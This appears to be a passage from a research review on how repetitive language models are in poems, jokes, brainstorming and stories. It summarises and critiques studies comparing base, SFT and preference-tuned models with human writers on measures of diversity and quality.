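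Matthews and Hamilton score repetition by taking the Jaccard overlap between two poems' content words, ignoring words like "the" and "upon", and averaging it over every pair of usable poems that a model wrote for one form and topic. A higher score means more repetition. The paper prints two haiku about incarceration. OLMo 3.1's opens with "Cold stone walls confine" and Llama 3.2's opens with "Cold steel walls confine". The two poems share 3 of their 19 distinct content words, an overlap of 0.16.

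That is also the average for two haiku by the same model on the same topic (0.159), the highest of any form. Couplets had the lowest, at 0.082, and the other forms scored between 0.10 and 0.136. These scores are hard to compare across forms because the poems differ in length. Three shared words are enough for a score of 0.16 in a haiku, but two poems with 60 content words each would have to share about 16. Shortness alone doesn't explain the high score for haiku, though, since a couplet can be even shorter.

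The two OLMo versions repeated themselves least (0.096 and 0.097) and the two smallest Qwen3 models most (both 0.148). Each model ran at its own default sampling settings, which may explain some of the difference. Every model scored higher than a baseline that paired poems of the same form and topic from randomly chosen models, so poems by the same model share more wording than poems by different models.

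### Stock words, openings and titles

The word "light" appears in more than 40 per cent of every model's poems. Other favourites vary from one family to another:

| Word | Model | Share of its poems |
|---|---|---|
| quiet | GPT-OSS, 20 billion parameters | 66% |
| light | Ministral 3, 3 billion | 65% |
| world | One of the Qwen3 models | 63% |
| plea | Gemma 3, 4 billion | 53% |
| heart | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Nearly 50% |

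"Plea" appears in no more than 2 per cent of poems by any model outside the Gemma family, so the models have not all converged on one vocabulary. Matthews and Hamilton don't give the equivalent percentages for human poems, where "light" and "heart" are also common. Words specific to one model family are better evidence of a habit than these common words, because all the models wrote on the same topics.

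Model families also shared some poem openings but not others. The Ministral models began 16.8 per cent of their poems with "in twilight's hush". Gemma models often began with dust motes, which no other family did to a similar extent, but at least two families used each of the other common openings.

Models also added titles without being asked. "The Weight of Light" is the title of 1,219 poems by 11 models, and seven of the ten most common titles begin with "The Weight of". The Ministral models wrote many of these, partly because they titled at least about three-quarters of their poems.

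### How concentrated the words and rhymes are

To compare the models with people, Matthews and Hamilton use *concentration curves*. They count how many poems contain each word or rhyme pair, rank these from most to least common, and plot the running total. If a collection has 100 different rhyme pairs and 200 uses in total, and the most common pair accounts for 60 of those uses, the top 1 per cent of pairs covers 30 per cent of uses. If all the pairs were equally common, it would cover 1 per cent.

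| Share of uses covered by the top 1% | The 16 models | Published human poems |
|---|---|---|
| Rhyme pairs | 30.7% to 49.8% | 11.9% |
| Content words | 46.3% to 61.5% | 24.9% |

Matthews and Hamilton call their human baseline of 1,442 Poetry Foundation poems approximate. It is not balanced by form or topic, and published poets are probably more inventive than most people. It also combines many authors' work, whereas each model curve represents a single source.

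The difference in size is also a problem, because each model wrote about 70,000 poems, 49 times as many. A larger collection contains more of the rare pairs, so its top 1 per cent includes more pairs and accounts for a larger share of all uses. Suppose a poet knows 20,000 rhyme pairs and uses the second most common half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. In a small collection with 1,000 different pairs, the top 1 per cent is 10 pairs, which cover about 28 per cent of uses. In a collection large enough to contain all 20,000, the top 1 per cent is 200 pairs, which cover about 56 per cent of uses, even though the poet's habits are the same.

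Some of the gap between models and people therefore comes from collection size. Drawing 1,442 poems at random from each model, with a similar mix of forms, would give a fairer comparison. Comparisons among the models are less affected because they all answered the same requests.

### Rare words and rhymes

The same collection shows that the models can produce many rhymes besides their most frequent ones. Matthews and Hamilton looked up the last word of each line in a pronouncing dictionary and counted rhymes between lines no more than two apart. Even the model with the smallest range, Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters, rhymed 3,794 different words in 9,817 different pairs. The biggest Gemma model produced the most pairs, 20,077. Larger models used more rhyming words and pairs, with correlations above 0.7, but the share of their vocabulary that they rhymed was not significantly related to size.

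Matthews and Hamilton call this "laziness" because the models have a large range but seldom use it. They argue that similarity scores hide this range and make models look less capable than they are. This matters for tuning because a rhyme that tuning has made unlikely may be easier to recover than one the model never learned.

The evidence for a hidden range is mixed. A model that samples at random will eventually produce many unlikely words, so the list is long partly because it comes from 70,000 poems. Some of the words that only one family used are errors or formatting. The OLMo models wrote "unwavsystem", apparently because a special token replaced the apostrophe in "unwav'ring", and Qwen models wrote "unrelentless" in 20 poems. Most of the rhymes are harder to dismiss as errors, since an arbitrary error would not usually rhyme with a nearby line.

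The rare words make little difference to an ordinary user. If a word appears in one in 10,000 poems, a person who asks for 20 poems has about a 0.2 per cent chance of seeing it.

Matthews and Hamilton also conclude that the models approach human diversity when given rare or unusual prompts. Their comparison with people doesn't test this, because it combines each model's poems from all the prompts.

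### The standard chatbot poem

An earlier paper, *Does ChatGPT Have a Poetic Style?* (Walsh, Preus and Gronski, 2024), found that chatbots also reuse the same structures in their poems. It compared 2,880 poems each from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, covering 24 forms and styles and 40 subjects, with about 3,700 human poems from two poetry websites.

| | Human poems | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems with a four-line stanza | 18.4% | 70.4% | 63.3% |
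| Share of stanzas with four lines | 16.7% | 66.8% | 59.6% |

Only four of the 24 requested forms, such as the ballad, normally use four-line stanzas, so the requests don't explain these figures. When asked for a limerick about social commentaries, GPT-4 wrote five rhyming four-line stanzas instead. Both models also used "we" and "our" more than human poets did, even when the researchers left out holidays and other occasions that suit a collective voice.

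Some uniformity comes from following the user's request. Nearly all of GPT-4's sonnets had exactly 14 lines, while those by human poets and GPT-3.5 varied more. Some human poets departed from the form deliberately, but much of GPT-3.5's variation came from writing several sonnets in a row. GPT-4's sonnets could therefore vary less in length than GPT-3.5's because GPT-4 followed the request better.

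### Rhyme in base and tuned Llama 3.1

Heuser (2025), in *Cultural Collapse*, collected about 15,000 poems from nine tuned models to measure how often the models rhyme. He used a program that counts a poem as rhymed if at least four lines in ten rhyme exactly. When the prompt didn't mention form, 95 per cent of the poems rhymed on average. When the prompt ruled out rhyme or asked for an unrhymed style, such as free verse, 53 per cent still did. Only 4 per cent of the poems by postwar poets in Heuser's historical collection rhymed.

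Heuser also compared the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1. He gave each model the first five lines of a historical poem and its total number of lines, and had it write the rest. He removed any completion that closely matched lines from the original, since the model might have memorized them. In completions of postwar poems, the tuned version rhymed about 60 per cent of the time and the base version about 10 per cent. The tuned version rhymed more often for every earlier period too.

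This is good evidence that post-training made Llama's verse more conventional, but a higher rate of rhyme does not necessarily mean lower diversity. If two completions of postwar poems are chosen at random, the chance that one rhymes and the other doesn't is 18 per cent for the base model and 48 per cent for the tuned model. On this one feature, the tuned model's completions were more varied, although they were less like the poems they continued. By the same measure, postwar human poets are very uniform, because almost none of them rhyme.

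The comparison also covers post-training as a whole, so it cannot show whether SFT or preference tuning increased the rhyming, although Heuser describes the tuned version as a product of RLHF. Another limit is that a base model may drift from verse into prose, which would count as unrhymed.

Heuser tested whether pretraining data could explain the models' preference for rhyme. He searched for historical poems in an open training collection and checked which poems closed models had memorized. The poems he found did not rhyme substantially more often than the others. An excess of rhymed literary poems in pretraining is therefore unlikely to be the cause, but he did not check amateur verse or post-training examples.

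*'The Fourth Truth Of Pain' Graveyard*, a collection of models' attempts to extend a William Empson poem between 2022 and 2025, also attributes several years of less creative drafts to RLHF. This is one person's judgment of one project, and the models changed in many other ways over those years.

### Generators trained on human verse

Models without preference tuning can also be less varied than people. Chen, Gröner and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Diversity in Automatic Poetry Generation*, trained generators on large collections of human quatrains in English and German. Two of the generators were older systems designed for poetry. The rest were general language models, including GPT-2, Llama 2 and Llama 3, trained to imitate the quatrains, sometimes with labels for rhyme and metre.

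Chen and colleagues avoided the problem of unequal sample sizes by comparing 1,000 quatrains from each generator with samples of 1,000 human quatrains. They measured length, rhyme schemes, vocabulary and meaning, and checked for copying. No generator reproduced a whole quatrain from its training data.

The table shows some of the results for English. The first row gives the average share of distinct words within a quatrain. The second, MTLD, is the average number of consecutive words before the share of distinct words falls to a set level, so it reflects repetition across the whole sample. The third is the average cosine similarity between each quatrain and the other quatrain in the sample most similar to it.

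| | People | Llama 3 | Structured Adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different words within a quatrain | 87.7% | 92.7% | 88.9% |
| MTLD | 183 | 108 | 162 |
| Similarity to the closest other quatrain | 0.482 | 0.584 | 0.496 |

Llama 3's individual quatrains used more varied words than human ones, but repeated more from one quatrain to the next. In both languages, every generator's quatrains had lower lexical diversity (measured by MTLD) and were more similar in meaning than human quatrains. Structured Adversary, one of the older poetry systems, came closest to the human level on both measures, but in a small test, one annotator picked 11 of its 12 English quatrains as the worst in their group of four.

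Fewer than 15 per cent of the human quatrains had no rhyme, while most of the generators produced a higher share of unrhymed quatrains. Not all language models therefore rhyme constantly in verse as chatbots do, although these generators differ from chatbots in much more than preference tuning.

The generators' lower variety may come partly from the sampling settings. Chen and colleagues took these settings from an online version of Llama 2's chat model and used them for all the language models.

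### The same few jokes

The best-known count of repeated jokes comes from early 2023. Jentzsch and Kersting (2023), in *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!*, used ten differently worded prompts to ask ChatGPT for a joke about a thousand times, starting a new conversation each time. They received 1,008 jokes. Removing exact duplicates left 348, and removing introductory phrases and differences in formatting left 128. The researchers then grouped different wordings of the same pun and found that 25 jokes accounted for about 90 per cent of the total. (The paper gives both 917 and 909 as the exact number.)

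The most common joke, about a scarecrow who won an award for being "outstanding in his field", appeared 140 times. The top four made up 502 of the 1,008 jokes, just under half. The counts for the top five alone imply that two jokes chosen at random would match at least 7 per cent of the time, so someone who asked for ten jokes in separate conversations would get about three matching pairs on average.

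All of the top 25 jokes already existed, and Jentzsch and Kersting easily found them online in the same words. About half of the remaining jokes were variations on the top 25, such as a sad physics book in place of a sad maths book. Asking for a joke on a particular subject produced more original material, but the punchline often didn't work.

ChatGPT had gone through RLHF, but Jentzsch and Kersting had no base model to compare it with. Popular jokes occur many times on the web, so a base model might also repeat them. The study also covers only one model, now more than three years old, and the later evidence is much less systematic.

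*What's up with different LLMs generating near-identical answers?*, a forum post, reports that OpenAI's o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro all gave the same joke when they were asked for a funny one. The joke, that scientists don't trust atoms because "they make up everything", was the fourth most common in the 2023 study. When the models were each asked for five more, their jokes mostly differed, and only one came from more than one model. *Persona Generators* (2026) likewise reports that jokes from ordinary prompts cluster around a few subjects, including atoms and skeletons.

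An example in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) suggests that SFT alone can produce this kind of repetition. After ordinary SFT, a model's ten replies to "Tell me a funny joke" contained only five different jokes. Four replies were about a chicken at a séance and three were about atoms. A modified training method produced more variety, but some of the new jokes made little sense, such as a warning against putting clothes under trees because of the squirrels.

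## Brainstorming, by models alone and by people using them

People who brainstorm want a set of different ideas to choose from, so repetition hurts them more than it hurts someone who needs one good answer. If ten people each propose a product, and each product has an independent 10 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65 per cent. If a chatbot instead gives all ten the same idea, with a 15 per cent chance of success, each person has a better idea, but the group's chance of at least one success falls to 15 per cent.

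### Two tests of divergent thinking

Psychologists use short tests to measure *divergent thinking*, the ability to produce many different ideas. In the *alternative uses task* (AUT), people list unusual uses for a common object. *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity* gives the example of a brick, where building a house is a typical answer and using it as a paperweight is a more creative one. Raters traditionally score the number of uses, their originality, how much they differ from one another and how detailed they are. In the *divergent association task* (DAT), people list ten nouns that are as unrelated to one another as possible.

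Many researchers now score both tests with word embeddings. In the AUT, a use is scored as more original the further its embedding is from the object's. The DAT score is the mean pairwise cosine distance between the words in one list, multiplied by 100.

Neither score compares one answer with another. A model that gave the same ten unrelated words on every run could score 80 each time. Ten people who each listed words about their own hobby would get low scores, although their lists would have little in common. Wenger and Kenett cite earlier work in which GPT models' DAT answers overlapped from run to run even when each answer scored well.

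Models can therefore score high on these tests with very little diversity. Hubert, Awa and Zabelina (2024), in *The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models is more creative*, gave the AUT, the DAT and a third test to GPT-4 and 151 people, and found GPT-4 more creative on all three. Huang, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners*, reviewed research up to June 2026 and found that models beat the average person in most independent comparisons. They add that this advantage depends partly on how many ideas the models list, and that the best people still do better.

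### Similar answers from different models

Wenger and Kenett measured originality and diversity in the same experiment. They gave the AUT and DAT to 22 tuned models and 102 people recruited online. They also used *forward flow*, in which a participant starts from a given word and keeps writing the next word that comes to mind, up to 20 times. The main comparison included only seven models, each from a different developer.

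To measure variability, Wenger and Kenett combined everything a participant wrote for a prompt into one text and computed its embedding. They averaged the cosine distance between the embeddings of different participants, treating each model as one participant.

| | Originality, models | Originality, people | Variability, models | Variability, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative uses | 0.711 | 0.696 | 0.459 | 0.738 |
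| Forward flow | 0.603 | 0.637 | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Divergent association | 0.801 | 0.753 | 0.665 | 0.819 |

Wenger and Kenett describe the models and people as about equally original. That description fits the AUT best, because people did moderately better on forward flow and the models did clearly better on the DAT. On all three tests, the models' answers resembled one another much more than people's did.

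Some of the AUT gap may come from the length or number of the answers. When Wenger and Kenett kept only one-word uses, variability was 0.708 for the models and 0.850 for people, which halves the gap. The number of uses could matter because the embedding of a long list tends towards an average for its topic, which makes long lists look alike. The DAT avoids both problems by fixing the number and length of the answers, and the models still varied less than people did.

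Five Llama models were only slightly more alike than models from different developers. Their average AUT variability was 0.441, compared with 0.445 for the unrelated models on the same objects. Someone who consults chatbots from several developers therefore gains less variety than the number of developers suggests.

Wenger and Kenett also changed the system prompt, the opening message that sets a model's role. Telling the models to be as bold and original as possible, and promising them a $200 reward, raised AUT variability from 0.459 to 0.576, about two-fifths of the way to the human level. But telling them to be bland and unoriginal also raised it, to 0.492, so the request for creativity may not explain the whole gain.

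The published version, *Large language models are homogeneously creative* (Wenger and Kenett, 2026), reaches the same conclusion. The study compares different models with one another, so it doesn't measure per-prompt diversity. It also can't show whether tuning made the models alike, because all of them are tuned.

### How many human ideas the models reach

In *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, Yang, Wenger and So (2026) studied which human ideas models fail to produce. They tested five tuned models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on the AUT, the DAT and Harry Potter fan fiction. They counted an answer in a reference set of human answers as reached if at least one model answer had an embedding close enough to it. As a benchmark, they calculated how much of the reference set a second human sample of the same size reached.

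In their illustration, people suggest four uses for a rope: lassoing cattle, lassoing "cows and steer", making a swing and wearing it as a belt. A model suggests lassoing cattle, making a swing and using the rope as a lash. Two of the model's three answers are close to a human one. Those two cover three of the four human answers, because the two human answers about lassoing are nearly the same.

| Human answers reached | Alternative uses | Divergent association | Fan fiction |
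|---|---|---|---|
| Models at temperature 0.3 | 20.8% | 22.0% | 39.9% |
| Models at temperature 1.0 | 49.5% | 55.2% | 53.4% |
| Second human sample | 88.9% | 89.4% | 88.5% |

The models' answers were concentrated in the most popular parts of the human range and fell furthest behind the second human sample on unusual answers. Producing stranger ideas does not explain why the models missed human ones, because on the AUT at a temperature of 1.0, 91.7 per cent of their answers were close to a human answer, slightly more than the 90.0 per cent for the second human sample.

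The models also missed some common ideas. Yang and colleagues set the distance for a match so that half of the human answers had at least 15 others within it. At a temperature of 0.3, the models matched only about a fifth of the AUT answers. On average, therefore, at least 29 per cent of all the human answers had 15 or more close human neighbours but no match from the models.

The benchmark compares one model with many people, which favours the people. Yang and colleagues partly addressed this by pooling the answers of several models. Each added model covered fewer new human answers than the last, and the pool still covered less than the second human sample did, even though the pool contained more answers.

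### Few comparisons of training stages

Direct comparisons of base, SFT and preference-tuned models on brainstorming appear to be rare. Fortier and colleagues left base models out of their main comparison but tested the SFT, DPO and final versions of two Tülu 3 and two Olmo 3 models. They drew 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended questions from Infinity-Chat. For most questions, the average similarity between answers was already above 0.7 after SFT, and DPO and RLVR raised the overall average only modestly in these models. A similarity of 0.7 doesn't by itself show that the models were repeating ideas, because Schaeffer and colleagues found a median similarity of about 0.7 between answers with different ideas.

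Other studies compare only tuned models. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025) measured how much each model's answers to the same marketing prompt varied. Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview and Claude 3.7 Sonnet varied most, while Grok 3 Beta and two Llama models tended to repeat themselves. Models tuned for reasoning were not consistently more or less varied than the others. These differences suggest that tuned models need not all be equally repetitive, although the models also differ in pretraining.

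*IDEAFix* (2026) tested methods of prompting models for more inventive solutions. Some methods made individual ideas more novel, but ideas from different models remained similar and leaned heavily towards digital technology.

### Essays written with a base model, a tuned model or no model

The closest test of tuning in this setting is *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (Padmakumar and He, 2023), which studied people writing with a model's help. Padmakumar and He hired 38 experienced writers through the freelance marketplace Upwork to write argumentative essays of about 300 words on ten questions, such as whether college athletes should be paid.

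In each session, a writer completed three essays on different topics: one alone, one with the base model davinci (GPT-3), and one with text-davinci-003, an InstructGPT model tuned on human feedback. Padmakumar and He randomized the order and the topics, and collected ten essays on each topic under each condition, 300 in total.

Pressing the Tab key brought up five possible continuations, each up to 30 tokens long, which the writer could accept, edit or reject. Both models ran at a temperature of 0.9. The two groups relied on their models to a similar extent, asking for suggestions nine or ten times per essay and accepting about 70 per cent. The base model supplied 36 per cent of the characters in the essays written with it, and the tuned model supplied 32 per cent.

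Padmakumar and He had GPT-3.5 reduce each essay to a list of key points, then calculated how similar each essay's points were to those of the other essays on its topic:

similarity of essay d = (1/9) × Σ sim(d, d′), summed over the nine other essays on the same topic under the same condition

Here sim is Rouge-L, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. The researchers also grouped similar key points from all the essays and divided the number of groups by the number of points. The table gives this ratio for one of four grouping thresholds. The conditions ranked in the same order at all four.

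| | Alone | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average similarity of key points | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.166 |
| Different key points, as a share of all | 79.2% | 77.9% | 73.8% |
| Different five-word phrases, as a share of all | 99.1% | 98.8% | 97.7% |
| Similarity of the five suggestions | | 0.11 | 0.20 |

Essays written with the tuned model were significantly more similar to one another than essays written with the base model or alone. The difference between writing with the base model and writing alone was not significant, but the base model may still have had an effect, since its essays fell between the other two groups on every measure. Similarity increased about a third as much with the base model as with the tuned model.

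The last row directly compares the models' own output. The five continuations that the tuned model offered at a time were nearly twice as similar to one another as the base model's. Similarity here means overlap in wording, and the continuations were only about a sentence long, but the comparison does measure diversity per prompt in a setting where people were looking for ideas.

The effect on finished essays was much smaller, with similarity only 8 per cent higher than for essays written alone. One reason is that people wrote most of the text. If the tuned model supplies about a third of each essay, passages picked at random from two essays will both come from the model only about one time in ten, so even a large increase in the similarity of the model's text can raise the overall similarity only slightly. If an assistant drafted the whole essay, people's own writing would not dilute the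 effect.

Padmakumar and He's software recorded every keystroke, so they could separate what people wrote from what the model supplied. The key points that people wrote themselves were about equally similar whichever model they used, but the tuned model's key points were more alike than the base model's. The loss of diversity therefore came mainly from the tuned model's text, not from a change in how people wrote.

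The statistical evidence is weaker than 100 essays per group might suggest, because the main significance test assumes that the essays' scores are independent. They are not, since each comparison between two essays counts towards both scores and each writer contributed several essays. A separate test on the share of different key points, which reshuffles whole essays between groups, also found a significant effect of the tuned model.

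The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of preference tuning. InstructGPT models go through SFT as well as RLHF, and OpenAI built text-davinci-003 on a later base model than davinci, so the two models also differ in pretraining. Both are long out of date. Repeating the study with a current base model and its SFT and preference-tuned versions would be much more informative, but no such study appears to have been published.

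### Better stories that are more alike

Most other experiments compare people with and without a tuned model's help. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. They randomly assigned 95 to write without help. Another 100 could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, and 98 could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories for novelty and usefulness without being told who had help. Usefulness meant that a story suited its audience and could become a publishable book.

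| Change compared with no help | One idea | Up to five ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Usefulness | +3.7% | +9.0% |
| Similarity to the group's other stories, on a scale of 0 to 100 | +0.87 | +0.72 |

The gains went mostly to writers who had scored low on the DAT beforehand. With up to five ideas available, their stories improved by 10.7 per cent in novelty and 11.5 per cent in usefulness. Writers with high DAT scores gained little, because readers already rated their stories highly.

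Doshi and Hauser measured similarity by comparing each story's embedding with the average embedding of all the others in its group. The increases in similarity were statistically significant but are difficult to interpret. Doshi and Hauser note that similarity scores for unaided stories spanned 8.1 points, so the larger increase equals 10.7 per cent of that range. However, a range depends on the two most extreme stories, so comparing the increases with the typical spread would be more useful.

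Access to GPT-4 also made the stories more similar to its ideas, by slightly more than four points. Unaided stories had an average similarity of 82.9 to a randomly chosen GPT-4 idea on the same topic, which the writers had never seen. Doshi and Hauser conclude that the writers anchored on the idea they received. They had also considered that an idea might act as a springboard to many different plots, which fits the novelty ratings but not the similarity scores.

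Offering more ideas did little to restore variety. Writers in the five-idea group requested 2.55 on average, and their stories were nearly as similar to one another as those in the one-idea group. If GPT-4's ideas were alike, that could explain the result, but the comparison doesn't show how similar they were.

### Toys made from a brick and a fan

In earlier randomized experiments, Lee and Chung asked people to come up with gifts, design toys or find new uses for household items, with or without ChatGPT. Each person submitted one idea. The ideas from people who used ChatGPT were more original and useful than those from people who worked unaided or used a search engine, according to Penn Today.

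Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch re-examined these ideas as sets in *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming* (2025). In one task, people invented a toy using a brick and a fan. *New in Nature*, a summary from the researchers' own Mack Institute, reports that 94 per cent of the ideas from ChatGPT users shared a concept with others. Nine people independently called their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". HR Dive reports that all the human ideas were unique, and that ChatGPT users produced narrower sets across five experiments. Accounts differ on whether the comparison group could search the web.

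The figure of 94 per cent can give an exaggerated impression of repetition, because an idea stops being unique as soon as it matches any other idea in the set. If any two ideas match with probability q, independently of the rest, an idea in a group of n is unique with probability

(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹

If any two ideas in a group of 50 had a 5.5 per cent chance of matching, only about 6 per cent of the ideas would be unique. This is only an illustration, because real matches come in clusters, as with the nine castles, but 94 per cent of ideas can match at least one other even when most pairs are different. The average similarity between pairs, or the number of distinct concepts, would measure the loss of diversity more clearly.

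According to Axios' *Study* (2025), GPT-4's ideas were more diverse than GPT-3.5's but far less diverse than people's. Yang and colleagues report that Anderson and colleagues (2024) found that people who used ChatGPT produced ideas more similar in meaning.

### What a group without help cannot control for

Because Doshi and Hauser assigned access to GPT-4 at random, their experiment shows that access made stories more alike, but not that GPT-4's tuning was the cause. The stories would probably also have converged if all the writers had taken their ideas from the same human author or from one short book of prompts.

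Separating these explanations would require at least two more groups. One would receive ideas from the base model, filtered to be as usable as the tuned model's, and the other would receive ideas written by many different people. The gap between the base and tuned groups would estimate the effect of post-training, and the group with human ideas would show how much convergence comes from receiving any suggestion. Padmakumar and He's experiment has a base-model group but no group with human suggestions.

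A chatbot's effect on people may extend beyond the text it supplies. Padmakumar and He found no change in what people wrote themselves, but they studied single writing sessions and warned that repeated use could have a different effect. PsyPost reports on a later analysis of several studies, some of which gave participants new creative tasks after they had used a model. The results suggest that participants' ideas remained more alike in those tasks, although the researchers call this evidence preliminary.

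## Results when only good answers are counted

Shypula and colleagues argue that a measure of diversity should give little credit for differences between useless answers, because a writer who gets eight incoherent story ideas out of ten has only two to use, however different the eight are. They call diversity measured this way *effective semantic diversity*. They found that tuned models wrote more diverse stories and programs than base models by this measure, although base models scored higher when quality was ignored. This is the main evidence against the view that tuning leaves users with less variety.

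### Weighting differences by quality

For stories, a language model rates the quality of each story, V, and the similarity of each pair, Sim, both between 0 and 1. The distance between stories a and b is then

d(a, b) = V(a) × V(b) × (1 − Sim(a, b))

A model's score on a prompt is the average of d over pairs of its stories. In the invented figures below, all of a model's stories have the same quality and all pairs of them are equally similar.

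| | Quality | Similarity | Unweighted diversity | Effective diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.128 |
| Tuned model | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.243 |
| Base model, rated higher | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.288 |

The tuned model's stories are much more alike than the base model's, but its effective diversity is nearly twice as high. The ranking would have reversed if the judge had rated the base model's stories above about 0.55 instead of 0.4.

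Quality has this much influence because the formula multiplies by the quality of each story in a pair. When all of a model's stories have quality q, its effective diversity is q² times its unweighted diversity, so halving the quality lowers the score as much as removing three-quarters of the diversity. If the formula used the average quality of the two stories instead of the product, the base model would score higher on the original figures, 0.32 to 0.27. Multiplying makes sense for a user who needs both stories to be good, but the general idea of effective diversity doesn't determine how heavily to penalize a mediocre story.

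In Karouzos and colleagues' study, the final Olmo 3 models kept about 37 per cent of the base model's embedding distance on stories. If unweighted diversity, 1 − Sim, also fell to 37 per cent of the base model's, then by the same arithmetic the tuned stories would need about 1.6 times the base model's quality rating to match its effective diversity. The study compared stories in pairs and gave them no absolute ratings, so it can't show whether they reached that level.

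Shypula and colleagues study programs, which can be checked by running them, without a judge. They count a program as valid if it runs without errors and returns something for every test input. They define the effective diversity of a set of programs as the number of valid programs that behave differently from one another, divided by the size of the set.

### Stories and programs by Llama and Tulu models

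Shypula and colleagues tested small and large base models from Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, along with Meta's tuned versions and the Tulu 2 and Tülu 3 checkpoints. They used 100 story premises from Reddit's WritingPrompts and 108 programming tasks, which they made by removing the question from competition problems. Each programming prompt gave a description of the input, an example and an empty function, which the model could fill in with any computation. Each model answered every prompt 32 times in each of three formats: no examples, two examples, and two examples that included reasoning.

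The table gives the results as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by a standard deviation. A positive value means the model named second scored higher, and values above 0.8 or below -0.8 conventionally count as large. Unweighted diversity is based on the judge's similarity ratings for stories and on code embeddings for programs.

| | Unweighted diversity | Effective diversity |
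|---|---|---|
| **Stories** | | |
| Base to SFT | −2.61 | +1.66 |
| Base to preference-tuned | −4.58 | +1.53 |
| SFT to preference-tuned | −2.39 | +1.54 |
| **Programs** | | |
| Base to SFT | −0.42 | +1.36 |
| Base to preference-tuned | −2.29 | +1.29 |
| SFT to preference-tuned | −1.86 | +0.77 |

Taking quality into account reverses every comparison. In stories, larger models went from slightly less diverse than smaller ones before quality weighting (−0.20) to more diverse after it (+0.53). Tuned models also scored higher on Padmakumar and colleagues' measure of novelty, which includes quality.

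These values of d are based on each model's average score, so the standard deviation reflects differences among models and prompt formats, not among stories. They therefore don't measure how much more variety a reader would notice.

The label "preference-tuned" is also broad, covering every model trained with DPO or reinforcement learning. Models trained with reinforcement learning had the largest gain over SFT on stories (+2.76), while DPO alone had a smaller effect (+0.96). The larger result provides no evidence about RLHF, because the only reinforcement learning models with a matching SFT checkpoint are from the Tülu 3 family, which is trained with DPO and then RLVR.

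### More valid programs, but more duplicates

Shypula and colleagues then compared only the valid programs. Those from preference-tuned models were less diverse than those from SFT models (−1.31), and those from models trained with reinforcement learning were even less diverse (−3.12). Preference tuning made the valid programs more repetitive but increased their number enough to offset this.

Suppose an SFT model writes 32 programs, of which 8 are valid, and those 8 do 7 different things. After preference tuning, 24 of 32 are valid, and those 24 do 10 different things. Effective diversity rises from 7/32 (22 per cent) to 10/32 (31 per cent), but redundancy among the valid programs also rises, from 1 in 8 to 14 in 24.

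Which comparison matters depends on how much work it takes to reject a bad answer. Someone who can inspect only 32 programs is better off with the tuned model. A developer who generates programs in bulk and discards failures automatically could run the SFT model about 50 times and get just as many different valid programs. For that developer, diversity among the valid programs matters more, and preference tuning lowers it. Fiction has no quick automatic test, so someone has to read the bad stories to reject them. This makes the weighted score more relevant to stories than to code, provided the quality ratings are sound.

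The validity test is also easy to pass. A program that just returns its input would count as valid, so effective diversity in code measures how many different working programs a model writes, whether or not they are interesting.

### The scores behind the story results

Shypula and colleagues' appendix lists the story scores for each model on a scale from 0 to 100. The averages over the three prompt formats for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models are:

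| | Quality | Unweighted diversity | Effective diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 32.9 | 71.7 | 9.3 |
| Tülu 3, SFT | 57.2 | 58.6 | 19.4 |
| Tülu 3, DPO | 88.4 | 31.6 | 19.2 |
| Tülu 3, final | 89.1 | 28.2 | 18.8 |
| Meta's tuned version | 28.6 | 51.0 | 4.0 |

SFT doubled effective diversity. DPO then raised quality and reduced unweighted diversity, each by about half, which left effective diversity almost unchanged. In the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 models, effective diversity declined slightly, from 19.4 after SFT to 18.5 after DPO and 18.1 in the final model. Of the four Tülu models with both an SFT and a DPO checkpoint, only the smaller Tülu 2 gained noticeably from DPO, rising from 12.3 to 13.4.

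These scores are hard to reconcile with the paper's summary of the story results, in which preference-tuned models show a large gain over SFT models. They support the more limited conclusion that post-training increased effective diversity relative to the base model, mostly during SFT. The Tulu models scored above their base models in nearly every setting.

Meta's tuned versions of Llama 3.1 are an exception, with lower effective diversity than the base models at both sizes and in all three prompt formats. Surprisingly, the smaller version's stories also scored lower for quality on average than the base model's. In Karouzos and colleagues' study, by contrast, GPT-4.1 mini preferred the tuned Olmo 3 models' stories to the base model's more than 90 per cent of the time. The prompt format may be partly responsible for the Llama results, because adding two examples to the prompt reduced the 70-billion-parameter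 version's quality from 69 to 36. But even without examples, that version's effective diversity was 11.3, compared with 18.0 for the base model.

A smaller follow-up used ten prompts for each of three kinds of writing. Preference-tuned models scored higher than SFT models on stories (+0.62) and argumentative essays (+0.49), but not significantly higher on brainstorming (+0.15). When Shypula and colleagues replaced the continuous weights with a pass mark of 0.5, the brainstorming difference fell to −0.02. Ten prompts are too few to rule out a modest effect, but brainstorming is the task for which users most need varied, good answers.

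### One model as judge of both quality and similarity

GPT-4.1 mini rated both the quality and the similarity of the stories. In the follow-up, its quality score combined ratings for readability, relevance to the prompt, narrative technique, presentation, plot and originality. A base model can lose points for relevance or formatting because it hasn't been trained to answer requests. Those faults make a story less useful, but a better opening or light editing might fix some of them.

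The judge rates the quality of one story at a time, so its originality rating can't account for repetition. A story about a lighthouse keeper named Elias may get a high originality rating even if the same model has written it many times. The similarity rating is supposed to catch this, so the result depends on the same judge detecting shared plots behind different wording.

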